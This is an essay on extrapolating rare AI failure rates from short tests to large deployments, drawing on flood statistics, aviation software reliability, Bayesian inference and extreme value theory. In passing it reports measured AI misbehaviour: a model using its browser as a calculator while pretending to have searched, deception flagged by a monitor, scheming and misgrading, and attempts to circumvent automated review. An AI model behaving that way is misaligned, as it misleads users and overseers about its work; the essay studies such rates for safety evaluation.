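# Extrapolating rare-failure rates from short evaluations to long deployments

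## Failure rates, return periods and the gap between test and deployment

Before a company releases an AI system, it tests the system on a set of prompts or tasks and records how often it fails. Extrapolating a rare-failure rate means using that short test to estimate how often the same failure will occur over a much longer period of use. Hydrologists have the same problem with floods, and drug regulators with side effects, because their records are short and may not include the event of interest. The gap between test and deployment is unusually large for AI, and the most serious failures are also the least likely to appear in a test, so testers often have only a count of zero to work from.

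Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 313 queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., OpenAI) reports results on a private question-answering test with 360 samples, a coding test with 809 and a group of scheming tests with about 10,000. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, it takes users about a third of a second to send as many messages as the scheming tests have samples. The traffic has probably grown since then. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users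 in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

### Failure, exposure and rate

A query is one prompt that a model answers. A run is one complete attempt at a task by an agent, meaning a model that takes many steps, calling tools and reading the results. A failure is any query or run whose outcome meets the evaluator's definition of unwanted behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the tester tries to provoke the harm, what rule scores the answer, what threat the tester has in mind and how the tester samples. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three nested definitions on 9,000 answers per model: harmful answers only, then harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, then both of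 those plus gibberish. The choice of definition changed both the models' failure rates and the ratios between them.

Exposure is the amount of use, observed or planned, in queries, runs or hours. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, so multiplying it by the planned exposure gives the expected number of failures in deployment. The return period is the average exposure between failures, and when the rate is constant it equals one divided by the rate. The term comes from flood statistics, where it has caused a lot of confusion. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, and the US Geological Survey's guide *Recurrence intervals and 100-year floods* notes that two of them can come in successive years.

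A failure rate means little without its unit. Williams and colleagues count incidents per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. They track "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, or about once in 2,800 turns. If a conversation has ten turns and each turn carries the same risk, that is about one conversation in 280. Now suppose an agent takes 200 steps per run and fails once in 100,000 steps. That is one run in 500, and if each run lasts four hours, one failure per 2,000 agent-hours. A company running 1,000 such agents at once would see a failure every two hours on average. "One every two hours" sounds far more dangerous than "one in 100,000", though both describe the same agent. The conversion also assumes that every step is equally risky,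 which may be false.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p and that no run affects another. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, two runs are both clean with probability (1 − p)², and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n runs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is close to np while np is well below 1. For example, a one-in-a-million failure has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs. The approximation breaks down as np approaches 1. Over one return period, which is n = 1/p runs, the chance of no failures is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%. The average is still one failure per period because about 37%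 of periods contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. This gives an average of one harmful output a day. But the paper's formula also sets the chance of at least one harmful output equal to np, which is 1 here, even though more than a third of days would have none. The same arithmetic applies at the scale that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers, with a billion people using agents. If each person starts one run a day, a one-in-a-billion failure has a return period of one day.

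Real queries differ in how risky they are, so Jones and colleagues give each one its own failure probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ multiplies the terms for all the queries together. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is still exact as a forecast if queries arrive independently from a fixed distribution and the model answers each of them once. In that case, p is the average of the individual probabilities.

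### The rule of three

An evaluator who has watched n runs without a failure faces the reverse problem: n is known and p is not. The usual answer is to look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring, and to treat higher rates as implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

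p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for more than 30 patients, in response to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations. The approximation is good. At a harm rate of 1%, Kaur calculated that it takes exactly 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%, and the rule gives 300.

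So a thousand clean runs give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a million deployment runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. The last column below gives the chance that a test of each size comes out clean when the true rate is one in 10,000, a rate that would produce 100 failures in a million runs.

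| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 1 million runs at that bound | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | less than 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | practically zero |

The true rate may lie anywhere below the bound, so it would be a mistake to forecast 3,000 failures from a thousand clean runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, though adopted out of caution, can backfire when they are used in further predictions or decisions. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make the stated frequency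 higher than the real one.

Upper bounds on the failure rate are also poor for comparing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the common case in which 2,000 runs per model produce no failures. The original model and a version with further training then get the same bound, 0.15%, so the developer cannot tell whether the extra training made failures rarer.

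The rule also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that they check, for any zero count, how thorough the detection was and how many patients the investigators studied and for how long. Williams and colleagues quantified the effect of imperfect detection. They had about 700,000 sampled items from real use, for which the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004%. But they were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet described, so they assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These two assumptions raised the lowest rate they could rule out to 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher.

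### Unusual inputs and unlikely outputs

A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is unusual, or because the input is ordinary but the model seldom gives the bad answer to it. The second can happen because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

Angell and colleagues measured how many failures the second kind of rarity can hide. They gave the 313 StrongREJECT queries to five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak (a trick for getting past that training). They first took one answer per query, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. They then took 10,000 random answers per query and had a separate model judge which were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries in the single-answer test, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in the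 repeated test. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. These queries all asked for something harmful, so the results don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, but they do show that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Even heavy resampling can miss failures, since a given prompt may produce an unsafe answer only once in a million tries. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) contrasts that rate with testing budgets of around ten answers per prompt.

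Suppose two models both fail once in a million queries overall. Model A always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest, while Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query. A test that takes one answer per query cannot distinguish them, however long it runs. If the evaluator instead samples 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries, Model B has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, as it would in any million answers. Model A has a 0.1% chance, because the 1,000 queries almost certainly don't include one that triggers the failure. Repeated sampling can estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, but only for queries included in the test.

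### The survival function and the quantile

Once each test query has a number, such as its elicitation probability, the evaluator has more information than a count of zero failures. The survival function S(x) is the share of queries whose number is higher than x. If 10 out of 1,000 test queries have an elicitation probability above 2%, then S(0.02) is 0.01. Conversely, a quantile is the threshold that a given share of queries exceed. In this example, the riskiest hundredth of queries exceed 2%. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the threshold exceeded by the top 1/n of queries.

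Flood engineers use the same two ideas. In the USGS's illustration, a river's 50-year flood might be a flow of 10,000 cubic feet per second and its 100-year flood a flow of 15,000. Each flow is a quantile, which engineers also call a return level. The 63% result also applies to queries. Each of n randomly drawn queries has a 1/n chance of reaching Q(n), so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

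A test of 1,000 queries can estimate the survival function only down to about one in 1,000, but a deployment of a million queries requires an estimate of Q(1,000,000). An evaluator must therefore assume the curve's shape beyond the last observation. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, offers candidate shapes, the best known of which is the generalized Pareto distribution.

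### What the arithmetic leaves open

Extrapolation assumes that the visible part of the tail, meaning the riskiest queries in the test, can be used to predict the part that no test has reached. There is evidence that this assumption may not always hold. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a trial on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, in which the risk score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was lower than the highest score in deployment for all eleven language models.

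How does failure accumulate within a run? Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four milestones. The evaluators start an agent from a prepared state at each milestone, ten times over, and it never gets through, which is the reassuring outcome. They then want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment. If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, those forty results support that claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the progress it has made, they support it for only 10. (An attempt here is one try at one milestone, so even 169 attempts amount to far fewer than 169 full runs if the agent gets past the first milestone often.)

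Every formula so far treats runs as independent, but failures may cluster. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example in which some hidden condition holds with probability r, and every attempt succeeds whenever it holds. If r is 1%, the chance of two dangerous steps in a row is one in 100, but assuming independence would put it at one in 10,000. Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence, because a thousand runs that share the same hidden conditions carry less information than a thousand independent ones.

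Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which may not hold if conditions change. For example, a dam or a new suburb changes how often a given flood returns, and hydrologists then have to estimate the frequencies again. Conditions in AI deployments may change faster. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to the models' standing instructions during those periods account for an unknown part of the variation.

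## The view that only observed exposure counts

The most cautious response to these uncertainties is to claim only what direct testing supports. On this view, a record with no failures justifies the rule-of-three bound, and anyone who wants a lower bound has to observe more runs. The fullest defence of this position comes from engineers who studied aircraft and nuclear software in the early 1990s. They examined ways a developer might avoid longer tests and concluded that none could support the very low failure rates that safety required.

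### Ten billion hours

The usual safety requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. AI agents could accumulate hours much faster. A million agents running round the clock would log 8.8 billion hours a year, so even at one failure per billion hours they would fail about nine times a year.

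By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the average wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once cuts it to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 cuts it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

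An AI developer can run 10,000 copies of a model far more easily. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But they warned that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Both warnings apply to agents. A four-hour run takes about four hours to test, however many others run alongside it, and then someone has to judge the result. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheaper computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then shifted to the test environment and the method for deciding which outputs are correct.

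### Debugging, redundancy and extrapolation

Developers normally fix each failure they find, and the failure rate may show a trend over successive fixes. Reliability growth models fit a curve to that trend and extend it. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the flight requirement, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that receives ten inputs a second. According to the fitted line, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

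The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes more testing and removes less risk. In one group of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a tester can't simply add the failure-free hours from before the fix to those from after it. This problem is probably worse for language models, because further training can change a model's behaviour on many queries at once.

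Redundancy looks more promising, but separate versions of a program don't always fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version and the system follows the majority. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could establish the first rate and calculate the second. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

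Independence is hard to check by testing in a more reliable system. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence implies a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times higher. A hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures, in which case the tester would probably conclude that the versions were independent.

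Any method that infers a very low failure rate from a feasible test has the same problem. It assumes something about rates that nobody has observed, and a feasible test may refute that assumption but can't confirm it. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a model accurate for moderately reliable software is also accurate for extremely reliable software. This is the best argument for counting only observed exposure, and it applies to the statistical methods AI evaluators use now as well as to those of 1993.

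### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a system with a clean record is to keep running without failure. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ and has run for T hours without failing. If the evaluator knew λ, the chance of t more clean hours would be e^(−λt), the continuous version of (1 − p)ⁿ. Since λ is unknown, they use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the plausibility of each rate before the test, called the prior, by the chance that this rate would have produced the observed record.

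Their vague prior treats all rates as equally plausible. A rate of λ produces T clean hours with probability e^(−λT), so after the test the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λT). Multiplying by T makes the total probability 1, which gives the density

f(λ) = T e^(−λT).

The chance of t more clean hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

∫ e^(−λt) · T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t),

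where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When t equals T, the answer is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, a 9% chance of 10,000 more and a 0.1% chance of a million more. An evaluator who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first observe a billion.

The same distribution reproduces the rule of three, because the probability that λ exceeds 3/T is e⁻³, or about 5%. But the flat prior is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs, because it gives as much weight to rates between 100 and 101 failures an hour as to rates between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it "rather unrealistic". They used it because a common alternative, which weights each rate by 1/λ, puts infinite weight on rates close to zero when there are no failures, and so gives no usable forecast.

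### Test miles and public miles

The best-known application of this reasoning is to automated cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

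If the cars do cause deaths, the distances become much longer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which human drivers would cause in 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than people, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this at the usual level of significance. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to show. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. This was close to the distance needed to test for less serious outcomes, since 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would have been enough to show that the cars' crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

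Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. These rates imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be chance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, also found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

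Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo's category combines them with serious injuries, which are much more common. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test.

Waymo accumulated these miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after the public had been exposed to the risk. The company calls the mileage data "retrospective validation" and bases its decisions about readiness on a separate safety case. It therefore relied on evidence other than counted miles when it launched, and later counts of serious crashes supported its judgement. But a good outcome for one company doesn't show that its method would have detected a dangerous car.

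### What prior evidence can add

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose team reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only how far it has driven. Developers take many precautions, so he thinks it is better to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify. He concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

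Littlewood and Strigini illustrate that dependence with a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing and needs even odds of surviving a million more. They replace the flat prior with a family of priors that have two adjustable numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, such a prior is equivalent to having already seen a failures in b hours. The chance of t more clean hours becomes

((b + T) / (b + T + t))ᵃ.

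With a = 0.11 and b = 837, the evaluator puts the chance of a million hours without failure at about 46% before the test and 50% after it, so a thousand hours of testing added only four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after such a test must already have believed in it beforehand.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. If b is 1 and a is just over 0.1003, the evaluator starts with a 25% chance of a million clean hours and also ends at 50%. The test can therefore raise the probability by more than their example suggests, although 25% is still generous for an untested system. The two priors also show how much the test's effect depends on details that few evaluators could justify.

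Conservative Bayesian inference avoids some of this difficulty by requiring only one or two prior statements that the evidence can support. The evaluator then calculates with the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident, before testing, that an agent fails in at most one run in 10,000. The agent then completes 1,000 runs without a failure, and the evaluator wants to claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000.

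The least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, which is the highest rate that the prior statement allows. It puts the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000, because among the rates that would make the claim false, this is the one most likely to produce a clean test. The chance of 1,000 clean runs is 0.905 at the lower rate and 0.368 at the higher one. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of

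(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957.

The evaluator can therefore claim a bound of 0.1% with nearly 96% confidence. Without the prior evidence, the evaluator would need 3,000 clean runs to make a similar claim under the rule of three. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of initial confidence.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean runs |
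|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30% |
| 80% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.085% |
| 95% | 0.01% |

An evaluator who starts with 50% confidence in the bound gains nothing over the rule of three, while one who starts with 95% already had the bound before the first run. Confidence in the original figure of one in 10,000 doesn't increase however many clean runs follow, because the least favourable distribution puts all of its weight at one in 10,000 or just above it, and clean runs cannot distinguish between two nearly identical rates. An evaluator could make progress by defending a further prior statement, such as that the agent has some chance of never failing, but would need evidence for that too.

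One possible source for the 90% is the record of earlier systems from the same developer. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n earlier products met a requirement, and the evaluator began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next one meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful predecessors would give 90%, though Littlewood and Strigini considered even this formula optimistic. The evaluator would also have to establish that each of the eight had a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 runs without a failure per model. The new model must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. I expect the similarity assumption to be weaker still for AI models, which often gain new abilities from one generation to the next.

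### Counting at AI laboratories

AI laboratories also rely mostly on counting. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes the normal practice as sampling many answers, labelling each one and counting the failures. It gives three examples, two of them from system cards, the documents in which laboratories report a model's tests.

OpenAI ran an automated deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them, or about 170 answers. That count puts the rate between roughly 0.15% and 0.20% with 95% confidence. Counting observed failures works well when they are this common, as long as the monitor is accurate and the synthetic prompts resemble real ones.

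The second example is a 2025 study of training against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini with this training produced no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.11%, which would allow about 1,100 cases in a million runs.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a rate of 0.0% and states that the model made no attempt to circumvent an automated review. It gives no sample size, so the zero does not imply any particular upper bound on the true rate. A laboratory could remove this ambiguity by publishing the number of runs and the upper bound next to each zero. OpenAI researchers published such a bound in their work on replaying real conversations.

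### Catastrophic failures and honest limits

The obvious objection to this view is that counting failures in test runs becomes less useful the more severe the failure is. Suppose a developer plans a billion runs and wants to be 95% confident that the expected number of catastrophes is at most one. The developer would need 3 billion test runs without a catastrophe, three times as many runs as in the deployment. A tester who relies only on these counts will always report insufficient evidence about failures this severe.

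Littlewood and Strigini accept this and call it "a benefit, not a defect". If the grounds for confidence are limited, the people who decide about deployment should know that. They can withhold the system, deploy it with limited confidence in its safety, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Choosing among these options is a political judgement about acceptable risk, and presenting an unsupported number would make it look like a technical finding. Engineers can also design the surroundings so that the software needn't be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate protection.

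Some engineers concluded instead that, since nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing, the aviation authorities were right to certify software based on good development practice, without setting a numerical requirement for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini reject this use of their argument. Good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and in 2011 they still found little hard evidence of how much it helps. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence testers can collect about it.

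I find their reply convincing as an argument against invented numbers but less satisfying as a guide to decisions, because a claim without enough support may still be true. American telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Someone who counts only observed exposure could not have endorsed them before they entered service.

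Whether evaluators can do better depends on how failures arise. Engineers can test a bridge with heavier loads than it will carry in use, because strain increases smoothly with load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no such measure of stress. Its failures come from specific, unobvious combinations of events, so good performance on one input is weak evidence about the next. Language models may be a partial exception, because the elicitation probability varies by degrees from query to query.

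## Extrapolating from peaks over a threshold

When risk varies by degrees, an evaluator can learn from runs that came close to failing as well as from failures. Dutch flood engineers learned from high tides in the same way. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they built dykes about half a metre higher than the highest water on record, according to *The 1953 Great Flood*. In 1939 P. J. Wemelsfelder counted how often high tides at the Hook of Holland exceeded each level and plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale. Above a modest height the points lay close to a straight line, as van Dantzig, Hemelrijk and colleagues recount in *Beschouwingen over stormvloeden en getijbeweging* (1960), the statistical part of a government report on flood defences. Extending the line gave an estimate of how often the sea would reach heights that nobody had yet seen.

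A line that is straight within the data may bend beyond them. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to extrapolating software failures. Extreme value theory partly answers it by showing that, under broad conditions, the far tail of a distribution can take only a few shapes. The evaluator still has to find out which shape applies and whether the data reach far enough into the tail for the theory to hold.

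### Block maxima and the three families

The older branch of the theory divides a record into blocks of equal length, such as years, and keeps only the largest value in each. If observations are independent and each falls below z with probability F(z), the largest of n falls below z with probability F(z)ⁿ. The maximum keeps growing with n, so one has to shift and rescale it to find a limit, much as the central limit theorem does for averages.

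Suppose that each observation exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The largest of n observations is then typically close to ln n. The probability that it is less than ln n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. Fisher and Tippett in 1928, and Gnedenko in 1943, worked out all the limits that can arise in this way. They can all be written as

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

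where μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ, the shape parameter, the kind of tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel family, whose tail shrinks exponentially. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, whose tail shrinks so slowly that a future maximum may be several times the present record. A negative ξ gives the Weibull family, which has an upper limit that no observation can exceed.

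If yearly maxima follow one of these families, the largest of T yearly maxima follows the same family with the same ξ, and its location rises to μ + σ(T^ξ − 1)/ξ. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) credits this property with allowing extrapolation beyond the observed data. For example, a fit to yearly maxima implies a distribution for the maximum of a century.

But block maxima waste data. The Hook of Holland record contained about 49,000 high tides but only 69 yearly maxima. In a sea-level example from *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach* (2016), using each year's 33 highest levels instead of only the highest cut the width of the 95% interval for the 100-year level by almost four-fifths.

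### Excesses over a high threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every observation above a high threshold u, whichever block it came from. James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved the theorem behind the method in the mid-1970s. The theorem follows in a few lines from the result for maxima.

For large n, F(z)ⁿ is close to G(z). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln F is close to −(1 − F) when F is near 1, gives

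n[1 − F(z)] ≈ [1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Now write this down for z = u + y and again for z = u, and divide the first by the second. The n cancels, which leaves the chance that an observation Y exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds the threshold at all:

P(Y > u + y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ), with σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. When ξ is zero, it becomes the exponential distribution, e^(−y/σᵤ), and when ξ is negative, it ends at −σᵤ/ξ above the threshold. The shape ξ is the same as for block maxima, and *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) notes that it doesn't depend on the block size. From here on, we write σ for σᵤ, the scale at the chosen threshold.

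The theorem describes what happens as the threshold approaches the top of the distribution, but it doesn't give a threshold high enough for the limit to be a good approximation. For the normal distribution, the limiting ξ is zero, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, point out that convergence is so slow that fits to normal data give a negative ξ at any practical threshold. Some distributions, including the Poisson distribution for counts, have no such limit.

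### Choosing a score and a threshold

An evaluator first needs a severity score, a number that rises as a run gets closer to failure and reaches a known level when the run fails. For an agent that must not delete files outside its working folder, the score could be the probability that the model assigns to a forbidden command, which varies continuously and is rarely exactly zero. A count of deleted files would be a worse score because it would be zero in nearly every run.

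The next step is to choose the threshold. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary runs, which may bias the fit to the tail, while one that is too high leaves so few runs that the estimates become erratic. Two plots can help with this choice.

The mean excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which the observations above v exceed it. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, and ξ is less than 1, this average is

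[σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises for a heavier one and falls for a bounded one. The parameter stability plot shows the fitted ξ at each threshold, which should settle to a constant. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes the usual rule, which is to take the lowest threshold above which the estimates look constant, allowing for their uncertainty. The guide adds that this takes subjective judgement.

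Statisticians have tried to remove judgement from the choice of threshold, but Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures and found none entirely satisfactory. They argue that in most cases the bulk of a distribution turns into its tail gradually, so there is no "correct threshold" to find. They do reject the simple rule of keeping a fixed share of the data. The share should shrink as the sample grows, and at least 20 or so observations should remain above the threshold.

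They also applied the procedures to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. For the procedures that fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the chosen thresholds ranged from 13.6 mm (663 observations above it) to 53.1 mm (34 observations), and the fitted shape parameter ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the 100-year rainfall still all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Many of the procedures that assume a positive ξ did worse, with estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest estimate is plainly wrong, since about 45 days in the record had more than 48 mm of rain.

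The agreement on the 100-year level is weak evidence that the fits would agree on much rarer levels, because the record is 139 years long and the estimate needs hardly any extrapolation. Two of the fits, with shapes of 0.08 and 0.24, gave 100-year levels of 110 and 125 mm, but extended to 10,000 years they give roughly 220 and 400 mm. An evaluator who tries several thresholds should therefore compare the results at the exposure planned for deployment. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that treating a single threshold as known to be right misstates the uncertainty of the final estimate.

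### Fitting the tail and computing the return level

The evaluator then fits σ and ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses, provided ξ is above −0.5. With 100 excesses and ξ near zero, the standard error is about 0.1.

A quantile-quantile plot checks the fit by plotting the sorted excesses against the fitted distribution's quantiles. The points should lie near the diagonal, especially for the largest excesses. Formal tests such as the Anderson–Darling test measure the fit with a single number. Both methods can only check the part of the tail that contains data.

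Let ζ be the share of runs above the threshold. The chance that a run's score exceeds some level x above u is ζ multiplied by the generalized Pareto tail:

P(Y > x) = ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for x gives the return level for a return period of m runs:

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1].

When ξ is zero, this becomes u + σ ln(mζ), so every tenfold increase in exposure raises the return level by the same amount, 2.3σ, which gives Wemelsfelder's straight line. Each tenfold increase adds more than the last if ξ is positive and less if ξ is negative. An evaluator who knows the level at which a run fails can calculate the failure rate by putting that level into the first formula.

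The evaluator should report a confidence interval with the estimate. The simplest kind is symmetric around the estimate, which suits extrapolated quantities badly because the data usually rule out low return levels much more firmly than high ones. A profile likelihood interval is better because it can extend much further on one side than on the other. To compute it, the evaluator takes each candidate return level and finds the σ and ξ that fit the data best while producing exactly that level. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

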